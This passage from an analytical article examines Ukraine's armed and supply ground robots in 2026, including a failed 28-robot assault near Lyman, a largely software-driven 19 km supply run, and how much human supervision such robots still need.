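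In another attack, in May 2026, the 100th Mechanised Brigade used three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kg of explosives to their shelter. In July the 123rd Brigade landed an armed robot from an uncrewed boat on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast that commandos had raided in person two years earlier. The robot's gun had AI-assisted targeting, but Bidochko describes the gun as remotely operated.

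By the autumn NC13 was fighting in Operation Vivaldi, a large offensive near Lyman. The Third Army Corps says its troops recaptured 176 km² and took at least 250 prisoners. NC13 used exploding ground robots, among other things, which heavy drones carried and dropped. According to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, the drones can drop them more than 10 km behind Russian lines, and the robots then head for their assigned targets autonomously. If so, these may be the least supervised armed ground robots in Ukraine. But the article does not explain how the robots find their way, or whether an operator still decides when they explode. Reporters also sometimes call a machine autonomous when they mean only that nobody is aboard.

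The largest robot attack so far appears to have failed. Early in November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that the Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots against positions near Lyman:

| Robots | Armament | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Two AT4 anti-tank launchers each | Destroy light fortifications and vehicles |
| 2 | A Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher | Keep the defenders under fire |
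| 8 | An explosive charge | Blow up in the trenches |

The AT4 is a single-shot weapon, so the 18 launcher robots had 36 shots between them before somebody had to reload them.

24 Канал says the attack was remotely controlled and that this avoided any Ukrainian casualties. It does not say how many operators took part. One operator per robot would have meant 28 operators, about the number of soldiers in an infantry platoon.

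Russian sources say that small attack drones and air-dropped bombs stopped the robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes both the number of robots and the claim of a successful defence to the Russian side. The Russians had a reason to claim a victory, but they also called the attack a worrying development. Axe (2026) likewise reports in *28 Ukrainian Ground Robots Armed With Grenades And Explosives Rolled Out* that Russian drones were waiting for them.

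If that account is right, the robots failed because they were slow and exposed. A robot moving at walking pace takes 15 minutes to cover a kilometre, and it would be just as easy to hit if software drove it at the same speed. 24 Канал names jamming as the main obstacle to larger attacks of this kind, and recommends fibre-optic control or some AI. That advice is sensible for the next attack, but nobody has reported that jamming defeated this one. Axe expects the failure to matter little, because Ukraine can build more robots and the next 28 might get through.

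### Almost 19 km without a driver

In October 2026 Khartiia's Lava Regiment sent a supply robot along a 20 km route in the Kharkiv sector. Software drove 93% of the way and an operator drove the other 1.4 km, according to the regiment's account in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). In late November, Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) described what appears to be the same trip.

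The system works roughly as follows:

1. A different robot travels the route first and scans it with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. This detail comes from 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах*.
2. Software turns the scan into a 3D model of the ground.
3. The supply robot follows the model, while its cameras pick out the road, its edges and any obstacles.
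4. The software chooses each manoeuvre. The operator can adjust the route and set the speed for each stretch.
5. The operator takes over where the software can't cope, which on this trip was in front of dense vegetation.

The mission was a good example of supervised autonomy. The crew was still busy, but because nobody had to drive most of the time, it could watch for attack drones, mines and ambushes. Kopach, whose battalion ran the mission, told Militarnyi that the operator's job was changing from driver to dispatcher.

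One trip is weak evidence of how often the robot will need help in future. A single takeover in 20 km is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average of about one every 4 km. The route also seems to have been favourable. According to Kopach's interview, the software can handle on average only 20% to 30% of typical routes, because of rough terrain and barriers.

That difference greatly affects fan-out, the number of robots one person can run. If an operator must drive a share *s* of every trip and does nothing else, the formula NT/IT + 1 reduces to 1/*s*. If that share is 7%, one person could in theory run 14 robots. If the 20% to 30% refers to distance, the operator drives about three-quarters of a typical trip, and one person could run 1.3 robots. The higher figure leaves out the hours that Lava's crew spent watching for drones.

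If an operator also has to drive the scanning robot along all 20 km, a single delivery requires 21.4 km of manual driving, slightly more than steering the supply robot by hand. If the same scan serves ten deliveries, the average falls to 3.4 km per delivery. Other robots can reuse the scan, so it remains useful even where each robot survives only three or four trips.

The scan becomes less useful when the route changes. The cameras should let the robot steer around a fallen branch or a small crater. If shelling cuts the road, the operator has to find a detour that no robot has scanned, and may have to drive the robot by hand over a working control link. But the regiment says it wants to prepare robots for weak or absent communications, when an operator could not take over. A mine that the enemy buries after the scan may also look like any other patch of road. Militarnyi does not describe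 a run over a route that had changed substantially since the scan, which would be a much harder test than the one the robot passed.

Tencore has since announced a longer mission. On 2 December 2026, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that Ukraine's 429th Achilles Brigade and the company had tested AI Kit in combat. According to the company, AI drove ground robots on a 17-hour route at the front, in the world's first operation of its kind. Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that, in an interview published three weeks earlier, the company had called a mission from the summer only "maybe" the world's first. Lava's mission had also become public by then.

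How often a person had to take over matters more than who came first. Seventeen hours without a takeover would be remarkable on a front-line route, but if a person had to take over every ten minutes, the same trip would have kept an operator busy for two shifts.

### Out of danger, but still at the controls

Reports that robots attacked "without a single soldier" mean that no soldiers accompanied them at the front line. They don't show how much human supervision the robots needed.

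The evidence that robots have replaced people in dangerous work is strong. The ministry's count, the brigades' tonnages and the individual rescues all support this conclusion, and they would have to be greatly exaggerated for it to be wrong. If a two-person truck crew had made each of November's trips, soldiers would have made more than 60,000 individual journeys under threat from drones that month. This figure overstates how many journeys soldiers were spared, because robots also make deliveries where no truck would go. Operators and mechanics can also come under attack.

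The evidence for less supervision is much thinner, and it differs for each meaning of the phrase.

| Meaning of "less supervision" | Evidence from Ukraine |
|---|---|
| Fewer people per robot | Lava wants one operator to run several robots, but has not yet reported doing it |
| Fewer interventions | One takeover on a scanned 20 km route; far more on typical routes |
| Fewer decisions kept for people | Software chose the manoeuvres on that route; operators ran the armed robots whose control anyone has described clearly |

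None of these operations is a documented case of one operator running several ground robots at once. NC13 attacked a dugout with two robots, but the attack could just as well have had two operators as one. No published figure indicates that only a handful of people directed the 28-robot assault, which would have made it a strong example.

Officers of the Third Army Corps told Ukrainian media that using robots had cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent. This resembles the mission command that the 2015 workshop expected in 2050, but it gives more freedom to junior officers rather than to robots. Operators still steer the robots most of the time.

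### Russian robots, and other wars

Russia also uses ground robots for supply on a large scale. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally, which goes back to 2022, was only 3,213 on 23 November. Perhaps one count includes damaged robots and the other only destroyed ones. Both counts come from Russia's enemy, and neither covers how many people Russia needs to run its robots.

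Ukraine also says that these losses force Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If that is true, an army can quite quickly lose the main benefit of its robots, which is keeping soldiers off the road, when the enemy destroys the robots faster than factories replace them.

Conditions in this war suit ground robots unusually well. The front moves slowly, so a unit can scan a road and reuse the scan many times, whereas an army advancing 30 km a day would constantly be on new roads. Drones make the last few kilometres to the front so deadly that it is worth sending a robot that carries only 200 kg. Where there are fewer drones, one driver in a truck can deliver two tonnes, as much as ten such robots.

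Ukraine can also afford to lose its robots. The US Army's target price for a combat robot is just under $650,000. If one survived 3.5 missions, it would cost about $185,000 per mission, and few commanders would spend that to deliver water. An army with expensive robots would have to protect them better, use them less or make them last longer.

Bidochko, too, doubts that saving labour is the benefit other armies could most easily reproduce. Ukraine is short of soldiers and has spent years training operators and building workshops near the front. An army that bought the same robots but lacked such operators and workshop staff would probably benefit much less.
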